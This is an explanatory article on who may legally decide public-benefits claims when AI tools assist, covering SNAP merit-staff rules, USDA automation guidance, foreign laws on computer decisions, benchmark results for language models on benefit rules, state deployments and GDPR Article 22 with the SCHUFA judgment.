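# Human review and referral to the competent authority in AI-assisted decisions on public benefits

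## How a benefits claim is decided and who may decide it

Public benefits are payments and services that a state provides to people who meet legal conditions, such as having a low income, having a disability or caring for children. Before a household receives a benefit, someone has to establish the facts, apply the rules and make a decision with legal effect. Public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read pay records and letters, estimate whether an applicant qualifies, and flag files that look wrong. Human review here means that a person examines the AI output before it takes effect. Referral means sending the case, with its file and filing date, to the institution with the power to decide it.

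An AI system's output on whether, or for how much, a person qualifies is a preliminary judgement for as long as nobody with legal power has decided. The legally effective decision to grant, refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim the benefit is the determination. The competent authority is the institution, or the official within it, that the law empowers to make the determination. (In European Union law on social security across borders the term is "competent institution".)

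Much of the recent activity is in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food assistance programme, which the states run under rules from the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA). Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are turning to AI to reduce their workers' caseloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Money is part of the reason states are turning to AI. CBS News' *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits* reports that the states' share of administrative costs rises from 50% to 75% in October 2026. From October 2027, states with high payment error rates (dollars overpaid plus dollars underpaid, as a share of benefits issued) will also have to pay up to 15% of the benefits.

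### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a mother of two, paid every two weeks, applies for SNAP for the three of them and for public health coverage for the children. The agency asks for proof of her last month's pay, but she can find only one of her two payslips.

Under section 11 of the Food and Nutrition Act, a SNAP application counts as filed on the day the applicant submits a form with their name, address and signature, even if the rest is incomplete. The state has thirty days from that date to certify the household, which means finding it eligible and setting its benefit. The household's benefits then date back to the period of application. Households close to destitution must receive benefits within seven days, including any household whose monthly income and readily available money together come to less than its rent and utilities.

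The state must verify the applicant's income, and when she applies it must give her a clear written statement of what she has to do. Her claim need not be denied because a payslip is missing. USDA strongly recommends that states keep an application open if the thirty days run out before the household has had ten days from the request for a particular document to provide it. The state should also offer to help her get the payslip.

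For SNAP, an eligibility worker must then interview a member of the household at first certification, as USDA explains in *Regulatory Basis for Interviews*. The applicant must have the chance to be interviewed before any eligibility decision, according to USDA's *Core Requirements*. The worker may focus on whatever seems to make the household ineligible, but must allow questions and explanations of anything doubtful. Federal Medicaid rules, however, forbid a state to require an in-person interview for the children's health coverage.

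Only now do the rules meet the facts. SNAP normally sets a ceiling on gross income at 130% of the federal poverty level, which is $1,729 a month for a person living alone, according to Texas Public Radio's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026). Suppose that the ceiling for a household of three is $2,960. The regulations allow a state to turn two-weekly pay into a monthly figure by multiplying it by 2.15, since 26 pay periods a year come to slightly more than two a month. The payslip in the file shows $1,340, so

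1,340 × 2.15 = $2,881,

and she passes. But suppose the missing payslip shows $1,460, because she took extra shifts. The average is then $1,400, the monthly figure is $3,010, and she fails.

Whether she really fails the income test depends on factors the multiplication leaves out. Over 40 states use broad-based categorical eligibility, which lets a state raise the income ceiling to as much as 200% of the poverty level, and in many of them $3,010 would be within the limit. (USDA proposed narrowing this option in 2026 and estimated that 6.3 million people would lose food benefits.) Under the SNAP regulations, eligibility also depends on the income that the household and the agency can reasonably expect. If a caseworker learns in the interview that the extra shifts were a one-off, the caseworker has grounds to leave them out.

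The authorised worker then grants or refuses the claim, and the agency sends a written notice of the decision and the right to appeal. Any household that objects to a state action affecting its participation can have a fair hearing, which is an administrative appeal. If the state cuts a household's benefit during the approved period and the household requests a hearing in time, it keeps the old amount until the hearing goes against it or the approved period ends, whichever comes first. Even without an appeal, if the state finds through its own checks that it wrongly refused or underpaid an eligible household, it must promptly restore what it owes.

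Many claims fail before the agency does the arithmetic. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that one in three applicants is refused for procedural reasons. Some of those applicants were presumably ineligible anyway, so the figure is not a count of wrongful refusals. But it does suggest that people commonly lose claims over problems such as a missing payslip.

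### Why a correct calculation is not yet a determination

Anyone can do the sum above, including the mother herself, a charity with an online calculator, a contractor or an AI system, but doing it does not decide her claim. According to USDA's toolkit for the states, *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), a state may, with federal approval, let contractors run an applicant's details through a screening tool, but they must tell the household that it may still apply, whatever the tool shows. Even if the screening result is accurate, it binds nobody, because nobody has given the tool or its operator the power to refuse a claim.

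That power comes from statute. In SNAP, the Act makes the state agency responsible for certifying households, even where counties do the daily work. In common-law countries, a body that receives a power from the legislature must generally exercise it itself unless the law allows it to delegate. A large agency could not function if this rule were applied strictly, so the courts have relaxed it. English judges have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that civil servants may decide in their minister's name. Contractors and computers are not civil servants, so who may decide usually depends on a specific legal provision.

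A refusal from a body without the power to refuse may have no legal effect, even if every figure in it is right. The applicant also needs to know whose decision it is so that she can appeal against it, and someone has to be responsible for correcting any mistakes.

### SNAP: certification by merit staff

SNAP is unusually strict about who may decide a claim. Section 11(e)(6)(B) of the Act requires the state personnel who certify applicants to be employed under a merit system, in which the state hires and promotes people for their competence and employees do not owe their jobs to a politician or a contractor. The federal regulation goes further. Section 272.4(a)(2) (eCFR, *Program administration and personnel requirements*) reserves interviews for these employees and bars volunteers and other outsiders from interviewing or certifying applicants, with narrow exceptions for households on Supplemental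 Security Income, rural Alaska and disaster victims. In *Merit Staff Questions and Answers*, USDA interprets the Act and the regulation together as restricting both the interview and the final eligibility decision to state merit staff.

In the missing payslip example, the toolkit allows a contractor's employee, with USDA's approval, to open the mother's file, tell her how many payslips have arrived and how many are outstanding, and run a data match that might verify her pay another way. Only merit staff may decide that the file is complete, act on a reported change that could affect her benefit, or deal with a complaint about her particular case.

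USDA bases this rule on experience. According to the toolkit, when states used contractors in certification, the process came to involve many handoffs and many of the new staff lacked expertise in the programme; the federal government lost substantial sums and many applicants suffered. *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity*, from the anti-hunger group Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), adds that the rules are complex and that merit workers are nonpartisan public servants with long training in them. In 2010, USDA required federal approval for almost any contact between contractors and clients. In 2017, it allowed contractors to give out basic information on individual cases, citing efficiency and better service, but state employees still handled certification, as Augusta Free Press reported in *USDA expands flexibility, encourages program integration in SNAP administration*.

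The statute and the regulation are written about people, and neither mentions software as a possible certifier. The Act does mention automation when it lists "substantial increases in reliance on automated systems" for the work of merit staff among the major changes that a state must report to USDA. This can be read as accepting automation, since Congress evidently expected machines to take over some of the merit workers' tasks and required notice rather than forbidding it. It can also be read more narrowly, because requiring a state to report a change does not authorize the change, and the same section contains the merit requirement for certification. In its guidance on automation, USDA tries to reconcile these provisions.

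### What USDA requires of states that automate

The guidance in force is USDA's February 2025 memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*. It distinguishes robotic process automation (software "bots" that carry out fixed, rule-based steps on structured data) from AI (systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions). A state's obligations depend on which kind of tool it uses.

| The state's plan | What it must do first | Examples and conditions |
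|---|---|---|
| Bots, chatbots and voice agents of the kinds that USDA has already acknowledged | Notify USDA of a major change | In Georgia a bot fills in certain renewals and flags mismatches, and a merit worker recertifies. In New Mexico a bot registers applications from people the system already knows. |
| AI, or any other automation outside that list | Obtain USDA's approval | The state must explain how it reduces bias and how the tool affects access, merit staff, security and privacy. It must describe how it will audit individual actions for an appeal, and how it will monitor accuracy and equity. |
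| Unlisted automation that would carry out policy outside the regulations | Request a waiver under 7 CFR 272.3 | |
| Unlisted automation that would carry out policy contrary to the Act | Request a demonstration waiver under section 17(b) of the Act | A robust evaluation and cost neutrality. |

According to the toolkit, USDA must receive the notice at least 120 days before a major change. A state that makes the change before receiving the acknowledgement may have to reverse it, and risks losing its federal money if the change breaks the rules.

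Some of the listed examples fit poorly with the idea that a person makes every decision. In Illinois, a bot processes a household's periodic report if the household reports no change, and otherwise creates a task for a merit worker. In Texas, a bot compares the state's files with death records, and where it finds a perfect match for a household of one, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out. As described, this process can send an adverse notice before any merit worker has looked at the case. In practice, therefore, USDA seems to distinguish steps that involve no discretion from steps that call for judgement. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on accurate data, and death records occasionally include people who are alive.

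The approval requirement covers tools that flag case records "for additional review beyond standard case processing requirements", and several states now want such tools. Michigan's Case Accuracy Review Assistant uses AI and rule-based indicators to look for errors before a worker approves a case. In August 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan was asking whether the state had obtained federal approval before using it, Michigan Public reported in *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). A state spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist, not the technology, "remains responsible for every eligibility decision" (quoted in Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Newsweek, December 2026).

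*Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, from Digital Government Hub, records that the 2025 memo replaced a January 2024 version. No later memo appears to have replaced it by December 2026. In January 2026, USDA proposed new reporting on major changes and extra data collection on bots and on staff outside the merit system, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2026). The proposal concerns what states report about their tools and would not change how the tools are sorted in the table.

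### The merit rule under review

The staffing rule is less settled. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal civil service standards, advised that states may choose their own staffing methods unless another statute or regulation requires a specific one. USDA's memo *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (14 May 2026) said the department was still reviewing how this advice fits with section 11(e)(6)(B). In the meantime, states may request demonstration projects to test using non-merit personnel for certification.

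Both sides of the legal question have some support. The Office of Personnel Management's advice applies only in the absence of another requirement, and the SNAP regulation looks very much like one. But the Act refers to the current merit standards and any that the office later prescribes, rather than defining a merit system itself, so a state could argue that the Act's requirement loosens when the office loosens its standards. Even if that argument succeeded, the regulation would still expressly ban certification by outsiders unless USDA amended or waived it.

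Section 17(b), as quoted by the National Agricultural Law Center, allows USDA to "waive any requirement" as far as a pilot project needs it. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in Washington struck down USDA's approval of five state projects that used this power to restrict purchases of sweets and soft drinks. Mondaq's *District Court Vacates USDA Approval Of Five State SNAP Pilot Projects* reports her holding that section 17(b) is meant to make SNAP's administration more efficient, not to improve people's diets. A trial of contract staff fits that purpose much better than the purchase restrictions did. But she also held that USDA had broken its own regulation by not publishing notice of projects likely to have a significant effect on the public, and a statewide change in who decides claims could well be such a project.

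The May memo would let a state test whether a contractor's employee can certify a household. It does not cover certification by software, so a state that wants to use software this way must still follow the 2025 memo and, if its plan conflicts with the Act, request its own demonstration waiver.

### Medicaid: delegation to public agencies

The mother's other application falls under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, or under a related programme for children in families with slightly higher incomes. The Medicaid regulation, 42 CFR 431.10, requires each state to name a single agency responsible for the programme. This agency may delegate eligibility determinations to certain other bodies, such as the agency that runs cash assistance for families or the public marketplace for health insurance. The delegate must be a government agency that applies merit standards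 to its personnel. The single agency must supervise the results and can revoke the delegation.

A private company cannot hold the power to determine Medicaid eligibility, even if it supplies the software. The Medicaid regulation restricts only which agency may decide, while the SNAP rule also restricts which employees may conduct the interview, so Medicaid has more room for automation. Federal rules require states to renew Medicaid coverage using information they already hold when possible, and in many states the computer system completes these renewals without a worker. A merit worker can therefore decide a household's food benefits while a state computer system renews the children's health coverage based on the same wages.

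### Laws that let a computer decide

United Kingdom law expressly allows a computer to decide benefit claims. Section 8 of the Social Security Act 1998 gives these decisions to the Secretary of State. Section 2 allows them to be made by an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Section 2 does not require the responsible officer to look at the individual claim.

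Australia reaches a similar result by a legal fiction. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to be used, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions, and it treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own. Without this provision, Australian courts might find that no decision had been made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax case, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated template letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

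In Germany, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the applicant has supplied and the automatic procedure would have missed. European data-protection law also limits decisions made without human involvement.

None of these provisions distinguishes between kinds of software, which matters more now than when the British and Australian parliaments passed theirs. They work well for a rules engine, which is software that applies written eligibility rules to the facts entered and gives the same answer each time. An officer can read and test the rules, and can fairly be held responsible for the result. With a model that has learned its behaviour from past cases, the officer is just as responsible in law, but that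 responsibility is much harder to discharge because there is no list of rules to check.

### Accountability and judgement against speed and consistency

The best argument for keeping the decision with a person is that a worker can ask the mother whether the extra shifts will recur, which the payslips do not show. A person with a secure public post can also disagree with the software, or with a superior who wants fewer approvals, and can explain the decision at a hearing. USDA's past failures with contractors support the merit rule less directly than its defenders suggest when the alternative is a machine, because they came from too little expertise and too many handoffs between people. A good rules engine has neither fault, although an AI tool that sends every doubtful file back to an overloaded worker also adds a handoff.

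Merit staffing does not by itself produce accuracy either. Blake reports that the national payment error rate in SNAP was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, even though the law reserves certification for merit workers. Part of that error comes from what households misreport, and most of it is unintentional, so the rate does not measure the workers' accuracy alone. Still, a computer that multiplies by 2.15 will do so correctly however many files are waiting, and will treat two families with the same facts in the same way. A family whose circumstances have not changed gains nothing by waiting for a person to confirm that.

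This consistency is a drawback when the rule in the computer is wrong, because every family with the same facts then gets the same wrong answer, and the officer responsible for the computer may never see any of their files. Naming a responsible officer establishes whom to sue or appeal against, but it does not put anyone in a position to notice the mistake. The German approach therefore seems the most defensible of the computer models, at least on paper, because it allows the computer to decide only plain cases. The mother's claim, with one payslip missing and some overtime to explain, is not a plain case, but a person or system in the agency has to recognise that before a decision goes out.

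## How an AI system forms a preliminary judgement, and where it goes wrong

The AI system in a benefits office is usually several programs that do different jobs and fail in different ways. In the mother's claim, one program might copy her pay from the payslip and another might check that figure against the income limit. Others might estimate how likely the case is to contain a mistake, or compare the whole file with the state's policy manual. Some states use only one or two of these programs, so "AI checks the case" is a vague description unless it specifies which ones.

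### The parts of an eligibility system

| Component | Input | Step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that extracts facts | Scanned payslips, letters and forms | Finds the relevant values and copies them | Entries such as employer, pay date and gross pay |
| Rules engine | The entries, with tables of limits and deductions | Applies each written rule | Eligible or not, and the monthly amount |
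| Statistical risk model | Features of the case, such as household size and type of income | Compares them with past cases whose errors are known | A score for the likelihood of an error |
| Language model that compares | The documents, the entries and the policy manual | Looks for places where they conflict | A list of discrepancies for a worker |

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of writing to produce likely text in response to its input. For extraction, optical character recognition first turns the image of a payslip into text. The language model then has to pick out the gross pay rather than the take-home pay or the total for the year. *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) reports on a Medicaid article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who consider language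 models good at finding such facts in messy documents while flagging uncertain cases for a person.

The rules engine is the oldest of the four components and the easiest to test, because staff can run a made-up household through it and compare its result with one worked out by hand. However, it does not check whether the entries are correct, so a wrong entry produces a wrong result even when the calculation is right.

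A statistical risk model is trained on past cases in which reviewers have established whether the payment was right. It scores new cases on the features that went together with errors in those cases, such as wages that vary from week to week. The score does not identify which entry is wrong, and there may be no error. A language model that compares the file with the policy can name the entry it flags. But nobody has written down a complete list of what it checks for, and it may flag different things on two readings of the same file.

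Of these outputs, only the rules engine's answer is a full preliminary judgement, because only it covers whether the mother qualifies and for how much. A score or a flag can still change what happens to her, because a worker who receives one may ask for more documents, which the mother may not have.

### One wrong multiplier

Suppose that the mother finds the missing payslip. The two now show $1,340 and $1,460, an average of $1,400, and the income ceiling is still the assumed $2,960. The worker reasons that she has two paydays a month and enters a monthly income of $2,800. The correct conversion uses 2.15:

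1,400 × 2 = $2,800, which is below the ceiling

1,400 × 2.15 = $3,010, which is above it

With this ceiling, the slip changes the result for anyone whose two-weekly pay averages between about $1,377 and $1,480. In a state with a higher ceiling, the mother qualifies either way, but her benefit is too high. SNAP disregards 20% of earnings and reduces the benefit by 30 cents for each dollar of income left after deductions, so if $210 of monthly earnings is missed, she is overpaid by about $50 a month, or more if she also deducts housing costs.

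The extraction model cannot detect this mistake, because it has copied both payslips correctly. The rules engine cannot detect it either if it receives only a monthly income of $2,800. The risk model may give the case a high score because her wages vary, but the worker who then opens the file still has to find the mistake.

The comparing model has the best chance of catching the error, but the error is hard to spot because the two payslips add up to exactly $2,800, which matches the entry. Only a check against the conversion rule in the manual exposes it. A safer design has the system store each payslip with its pay period and the rules engine do the conversion, so that no worker has to choose a multiplier. A programmer could still write 2 instead of 2.15 in the code, but running test households with known answers would reveal that before the agency put the code into use.

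Even a correct flag can lead to a wrong refusal. If the model flags an income of $2,800 that should be $3,010, a hurried worker may accept the correction and refuse the claim. But if the claimant's extra shifts were a one-off, her expected income is $2,881 and she qualifies.

### Kinds of error and the traces they leave

A reviewer can find an error only if it has left some sign in the file. Misread facts are the easiest kind of error to find. If the extraction model copies take-home pay instead of gross pay, the payslip still shows the right figure. Anyone who compares the payslip with the entry will notice the mistake, provided that the agency keeps the payslip image and links it to the entry.

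Missing facts sometimes leave a trace, but a cash job that nobody mentions leaves none. A gap between pay dates points to a missing payslip, and a year-to-date total larger than the claimant's regular pay would produce suggests extra shifts. A language model may guess the missing fact or fail to ask about it. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, found that models often declared themselves ready to decide before they had collected the relevant facts. For a child care programme, models asked the child's age without first establishing that the household had a child. They also tended to ask only about the person they were talking to, not the rest of the family.

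A reviewer can spot a misapplied rule if the system records its working, such as "1,400 × 2", rather than only the result, $2,800. Language models can misapply rules in stranger ways than people do. Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Georgetown University gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, Georgia's policy manual and asked for the SNAP eligibility criteria. The criteria it listed included being between 53 and 59 years old and volunteering for a work programme. The model had apparently turned details of the work requirements into conditions for everyone.

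An outdated rule is harder to detect from the file, because the payslip, the entry and the result are all consistent. The only error is the date of the rule, so the system has to record which version it applied. Tests of AI models have the same problem. *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 2*, from Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, gives a sample test in which the right answer for a single person's maximum monthly benefit is $292. USDA adjusts that amount every October, so the answer key goes out of date just as the model does.

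A question of judgement may have no clear answer even when all the facts are in the file. One example is whether the mother's extra shifts will recur. Mello and Nagireddy give a harder one from Medicaid, the federal standard for "medical frailty", which depends on whether a condition is serious or complex and significantly impairs a person's ability to work. A bad judgement looks the same on paper as a good one unless the worker writes down the reasons.

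Conversely, a discrepancy may not reflect a real error. Axios reports that a small mismatch, such as slightly different incomes on applications for different kinds of aid, can deprive people of benefits for which they are eligible. The mother could honestly write $2,800 on one form, having added up her payslips, and $3,010 on another that told her how to convert them to a monthly figure.

### How accurate language models are on benefit rules

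Researchers have tested language models on benefit rules in several ways, but the tasks differ too much for the scores to be compared. The Georgetown experiments, which began in mid-2024, are the oldest. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the official manuals of six states and asked it 19 questions about each, its SNAP answers averaged between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, depending on the state, but between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. Most of what the model stated was right, but it left out much of what an applicant would need to know. In a separate experiment without the manuals, the models were weakest at giving current, state-specific answers about whether a particular income was within the limit. Two people graded the answers, neither of them an expert in the states' policies, so small differences in the scores mean little.

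The Georgetown team also examined whether language models could help write the rules engine, an approach called "rules as code". It concluded that the models can help but still need outside knowledge and human checking wherever the policy logic is complex.

Toles and colleagues tested a similar idea on actual eligibility questions. Their BeNYfits benchmark covers 82 New York City programmes. A model receives the rules in plain English, questions a simulated applicant, and then predicts which programmes the household qualifies for. The main score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "eligible" answers that are right) with recall (the share of eligible households that the model finds):

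F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, scored 35.7 out of 100. Random guessing scored 36.3.

In the next test, GPT-4o wrote a short program for each set of rules before the conversation started. The program runs until it needs a fact it does not have, then a language model asks the applicant for that fact and enters the answer. This raised the score to 55.6. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 46.2 when it asked the questions for a program written by GPT-4o, a higher score than any model achieved without a program. This is good evidence for letting code apply the rules and using the language model only to collect facts.

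The improved system was still far from ready to decide claims. On the set of households meant to resemble real applicants, it found 67% of the cases that qualified, and 44% of its "eligible" answers were wrong. It also had no way to continue if an applicant answered "I don't know", as someone with a missing payslip might. One of the researchers did the same task by hand on a small sample and got 90% right. The benchmark used simplified summaries of the rules, which probably made it easier than real cases. Toles and colleagues advise against letting such models make the final decision at any step.

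GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and developers have since released several generations of models. More recent tests, on different tasks, give better results. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues wrote 770 multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules, basing the topics on errors federal quality control had found in real cases. A chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85% correctly. Caseworkers from charities, answering without help, got 49%; guessing would give 20 to 25%. These caseworkers help people apply for many programmes, and the state's own eligibility workers have more training in SNAP, so the comparison does not show that the chatbot is more accurate than the people who make determinations. Choosing from four or five answers is also easier than working out what is wrong with a file.

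The newest large test is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It contains 459 situations that SNAP applicants and recipients might ask about, covering all 50 states. Policy experts listed the points a reliable answer to each should contain, and a model's score is the share of these points it gets right. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%. Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, scored 70.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, below the older GPT 5.5 at 60.9%.

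Vals AI's June 2026 study also varied what the models could do. Models that answered without searching the web or asking questions averaged 28.2%. The average rose to 32.7% with web search, 52.7% with follow-up questions to the user, and 58.4% with both. This fits what caseworkers know about interviews, but the size of the gain from follow-up questions depends on the scoring. In Vals AI's archived first version of the test, they added only about seven points, much the same as web search.

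Scores averaged 54.8% on questions about income and 56% on questions about verification, the two matters that decide the mother's claim. An AI model grades the answers, and it agreed with human experts on only 80.6% of a sample of points, so a gap of two or three percentage points between models is probably not meaningful.

Smaller tests show models improving quickly on particular questions. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* tested about 45 models on whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible for SNAP. The answer depends on the state. Texas limits the assets of every applicant, while most Californians face no limit (Willison, 2025, *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*). Propel found large improvements, but a single question cannot show how a model handles the rest of the programme.

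None of these tests reproduces the task a state gives a model that reviews cases, which is to compare a household's documents with the worker's entries and the state's manual. A model with the right manual and a complete file might do better than the Vals AI scores suggest, but it might also do worse, because real files contain bad scans and contradictions that written questions leave out. A state can find out only by testing the tool on its own files, including files without errors.

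### What the states are using

Michigan has gone furthest in using a language model on live cases. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the health department has used optical character recognition for several years to enter information from payslips and other documents, and people can check the result. More recently it added the Case Accuracy Review Assistant, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and goes through cases line by line, so Michigan now has both extraction and comparison. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the tool would also direct reviews to the cases most likely to contain an error.

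Knezek said the department had carried out 17,500 of these reads in three months. He also gave a figure of more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, but press reports differ on how many reads it covers. Michigan Public attributes it to about 1,500 reads, or $100 a read, while Blake attributes it to all 17,500, or less than $9 a read. Michigan Public's version is closer to Knezek's reported words. Both versions rely on the agency's own count of potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. Without that figure, nobody outside the department can tell how much of the $150,000 was real or how many families had to answer questions about a correct file. The lack of disclosure is hard to defend in a state whose earlier automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

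Blake reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on a statistical risk model from the software company SAS. The model scores the state's SNAP cases so that workers can start with those most likely to contain mistakes. SAS says that the model helped workers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months, and the state says that no household has had benefits wrongly denied or delayed as a result. Both SAS and the state have an interest in the model's success, and the published figure counts only overpayments. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully running by early 2027.

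Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning, but accounts of its purpose differ. Blake describes technology to reduce the state's error rate. When the money was still a proposal, FOX 35 Orlando's *AI could soon audit food stamps in Florida under new multi-million-dollar proposal* described AI that would determine eligibility as well as catch errors. Scoring finished cases and judging eligibility carry very different risks, so the state should decide which kind of tool it is buying before it signs a contract. In August 2026 seven members of Congress from Florida objected to spending the money on what they called "relatively unproven" technology. In November 2026 Marketplace called the states' systems "untested".

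Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that their tools assist caseworkers rather than replace them. Stanford Health Policy reports that six Medicaid agencies have committed to using AI tools to help with new work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, and that 21 more are considering it.

### The payment error rate and the cost-sharing law

The states are in a hurry because of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law Congress passed in July 2025. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, a state's share will depend on its payment error rate. A state with a rate below 6% will pay nothing. At 6% or more it will pay 5% of the benefits, at 8% or more it will pay 10%, and at 10% or more it will pay 15%. Blake cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states would owe a share based on the figures for fiscal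 year 2025. For the first year a state may choose between its 2025 and 2026 rates, which means that much of the evidence that will determine its share already exists.

The steps make small changes in the error rate very expensive. A state that issues $1 billion a year and makes $99 million in errors has a rate of 9.9% and pays $100 million. If it makes another $1 million in errors, its rate reaches 10% and it pays $150 million. Software that costs $1 million or even $4 million looks cheap by comparison, whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

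Congress allowed states with particularly high error rates to delay the payments for up to two years. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, criticises this exception as a penalty on states with better accuracy. A state with an error rate just above 10% could pay 15% of its benefit costs while a much less accurate state pays nothing.

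Critics mainly fear that the law rewards agencies for erring against applicants. Suppose the worker is unsure whether the mother's extra shifts will continue. If the worker approves the claim and a federal reviewer later finds that her income was over the limit, her whole benefit counts as an overpayment. If the worker refuses an eligible family, the main error rate does not change, because quality control measures wrongful refusals separately. An agency worried about its rate therefore has a reason to ask for one more document, or to refuse when in doubt. Phil Mayer of the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan told Michigan Public that AI in benefit decisions was especially concerning where there are "incentives to deny the benefits in error". CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* objects more broadly that a programme can be technically accurate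 and still fail to reach the people who need it.

Underpayments count as errors too, so a state has no incentive to cut an approved family's benefit below the right amount. Overpayments also harm families, because the agency can demand the money back after they have spent it on food. A tool that finds both kinds of mistake would help applicants, for example by flagging rent that the worker forgot to deduct.

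Whether a tool can identify wrongly refused families depends largely on the cases it learned from. A risk model trained only on payment errors has no examples of these families, so it cannot learn to recognise their files. To correct for this, a state could have reviewers re-examine a sample of refusals and add the mistakes they found to the training data. The results announced by Michigan and Nevada are sums of money and do not include the number of eligible families the tool saved from refusal.

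## When a recommendation counts as a decision

American officials say that their AI tools only assist caseworkers. From this, an applicant can learn who signs the determination, but not how much the caseworker adds to it. If caseworkers refuse almost every claim that a model recommends refusing, an applicant can reasonably object that the model has decided her claim. Calling the output "preliminary" does not answer her objection, because the word only describes the output's place in the procedure. A law can impose duties based on the output's effect on the applicant or on the purpose of the system that produced it.

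European Union law uses two tests. Under data-protection law, the test is how far an automated output determines what happens to a person. Under the EU's AI Act, it is what the provider intends the system to do. The two tests often give different results for the same tool, as they would if the mother with the missing payslip lived in an EU country and claimed a similar benefit there.

### Three conditions in Article 22

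The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), split the article into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling.
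3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A refusal of benefits clearly has legal effects, so the third condition is met when the output is the refusal itself. The second condition does not mention AI, so a rules engine that multiplies the mother's pay by 2.15 and sends out a refusal satisfies it as fully as a language model would. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The first condition is the hardest to apply, because the GDPR does not define "decision".

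Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Only the last is much use to a benefits agency, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly consent freely when they need the money for food. Germany's section 31a, which allows fully automated decisions in straightforward cases, is such a law. The safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. For decisions based on health data, as in many disability claims, Article 22 also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

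An EU country can automate benefit decisions if its legislature has properly authorised it. An agency is most likely to automate decisions without that authority when it believes its caseworkers make them all, because it has had no reason to check whether such a law exists.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA*, concerned a score produced by the German credit agency of that name. SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely the person is to repay a loan. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong.

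SCHUFA told OQ her score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary by Nathan Genicot. It outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

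The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's defence, which closely resembles what the American officials say about their tools. The Court held that "decision" is a broad term that covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal force, and can include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. To assess the score's effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role.

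In support of this reading, the Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision, and OQ would have no right under the GDPR to ask it for information about the logic behind one. She might have that right against the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court saw a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by treating the score as a preparatory act.

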